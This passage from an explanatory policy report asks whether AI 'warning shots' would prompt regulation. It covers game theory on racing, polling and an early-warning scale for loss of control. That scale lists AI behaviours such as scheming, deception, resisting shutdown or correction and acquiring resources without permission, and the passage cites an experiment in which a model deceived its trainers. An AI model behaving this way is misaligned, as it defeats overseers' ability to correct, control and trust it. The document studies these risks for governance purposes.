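The analysis considers three kinds of examples. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be shocking, but investigators might never prove AI's role, and governments would probably want more AI to develop vaccines. Impressive AI weapons would encourage armies to buy more of them. A cyberattack on essential services might be clearly linked to AI, but the likely response would be to use AI for defence. The American response to Mythos, which focused on finding and fixing software flaws, fits this last prediction fairly well.

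Past cyberattacks suggest that disruption to daily life gets more attention than technical skill. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut down its pipeline. Drivers across the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. A 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was more sophisticated but drew little lasting attention outside the security profession.

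The analysis does not refute titotal, because it postpones the case that titotal considers most important, an AI that acts against people on its own. It also counts a response as a success only if it would effectively prevent superintelligence, so a disaster that led to a useful but limited law, as Three Mile Island led to better training, would be a failure by this standard.

### Why an understood warning could speed up a race

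Even a warning that everyone understands may fail for the reason James Miller gave, that rival states do not trust each other to go slowly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines this problem with game theory. In a simplified version of the argument, a state believes its own AGI would be safe with probability *p* and its rival's with probability *q*. Winning the race safely is worth *W* to the state, losing it to a safe rival is worth *S*, and a disaster costs *D* whoever causes it. The advantage of going first is then

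*pW* − *qS* + (*p* − *q*)*D*.

If the state thinks its own AGI and its rival's are equally likely to be safe, *p* equals *q* and the expected damage from a disaster, *D*, drops out of the comparison. A warning shot that makes disaster look worse then gives the state no reason to stop. If the state trusts its own engineers more, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.6, each extra unit of expected damage increases the advantage of going first by 0.2. Governments usually trust their own engineers more, so a frightening accident could speed up the race.

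The argument depends on the assumption that somebody will build AGI. A treaty that both sides could verify would add the option that nobody does, and a larger *D* would then be a reason to choose that option. The paper acknowledges that a severe enough warning shot could work if it led governments to change the rewards, for instance by making developers liable for damage.

### Why concern might grow without a disaster

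A third group thinks people do not need to see a disaster to take AI seriously. A 2026 essay argues that past accidents are the wrong comparison, because most of them did not threaten the politicians who had to respond. It argues that advanced AI could kill politicians too, and that if they understood this, they would treat it like the threat of war. Its example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. Its author has also seen concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly in 2026. He or she thinks job losses could create the political will to act even if AI never escaped control.

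The nuclear example partly weakens the essay's argument. Governments understood the weapon in advance, but they mainly understood its military value, so they built it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. The Montreal Protocol better supports the idea that states can accept costs because of a danger they cannot yet prove, at least when the most powerful country has already regulated its own industry.

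Other polls on AI also suggest that concern can spread widely without a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites American surveys from 2023 in which 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction and about 60% supported a six-month pause. The paper argues that states have more room to cooperate as people come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful, but that concern does not necessarily lead to policy.

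A reader of the 2026 essay objected that logic alone will not persuade people, because their beliefs about such things are mostly emotional. The reader thought a warning had to be vivid but could be fictional, and suggested realistic stories, films or even video games. *The China Syndrome* may have helped Americans imagine a nuclear disaster, but most of the reforms came only after a real accident.

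### Agreeing on signs and responses in advance

People on all sides can support preparation, since it is useful whether or not a disaster comes. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a warning system in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. Analysts list the behaviours that would suggest people are losing control of AI, then record any evidence of them.

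The list has seven behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and gradually drifting from what was intended. The table shows, in simplified form, how the evidence determines a level.

| Level | What observers find |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
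| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two signs together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, deliberate concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

In an interview about the system, *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), Verma explains that level 4 differs from level 3 because people may be starting to lose the ability to reverse the situation. A government that wants time to respond should therefore act by level 3.

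Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applied when they wrote, but they report that all seven behaviours had appeared in deployed systems as well as in experiments, which rules out level 1 under their definitions. The higher levels are harder to tell apart. For example, "measurable harm" is one mark of level 4, but one official might apply the term to a single small accident and another only to a widespread problem.

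The larger weakness is that the levels do not yet come with responses. The think tank left practical measures to later publications, so an official who learns that the world has reached level 3 knows that action is needed but has no guidance on what to do. In Kingdon's terms, the system helps with the problem stream but contributes almost nothing to the policy stream.

Other proposals start to fill that gap. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recommends giving a government agency the power to investigate serious AI incidents and order companies to improve their safety measures. The American nuclear regulator already has similar powers and has used them after several accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, includes a suggestion that developers decide in advance which events they must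 report.

Governments could also make conditional promises to each other. A post listed in Reletter's *The Option Space* argues that "if-then commitments" might help the United States and China reach an agreement. Each commitment would impose a particular restriction only if AI reached an agreed level of capability or risk, so neither country would have to accept that the danger is close. On a smaller scale, a contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests describing a demonstration to politicians or military leaders before running it, and asking them to agree that a positive result would require action.

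The way evidence is presented also affects how urgently people respond. In experiments by Rachit Dubey, people reset their idea of what is normal every few years, so they hardly noticed gradual change. They felt more urgency when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a temperature curve. One plan for responding to warning shots therefore favours a prominent report every six months over a constant stream of test results. It also recommends deciding beforehand who will brief officials in the first 72 hours after an incident, when the media may settle on whether to treat it as one company's mistake or a wider problem with AI.

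Vague agreements about warning signs can easily break down. Elmore recalls that people in AI safety had long regarded an AI that deceived its trainers as a reason to stop development. When an experiment at Anthropic found such behaviour, experts argued about whether this was what they had meant. A commitment would be harder to reinterpret if it named the test, the organisation that runs it and the official who must act on the result.
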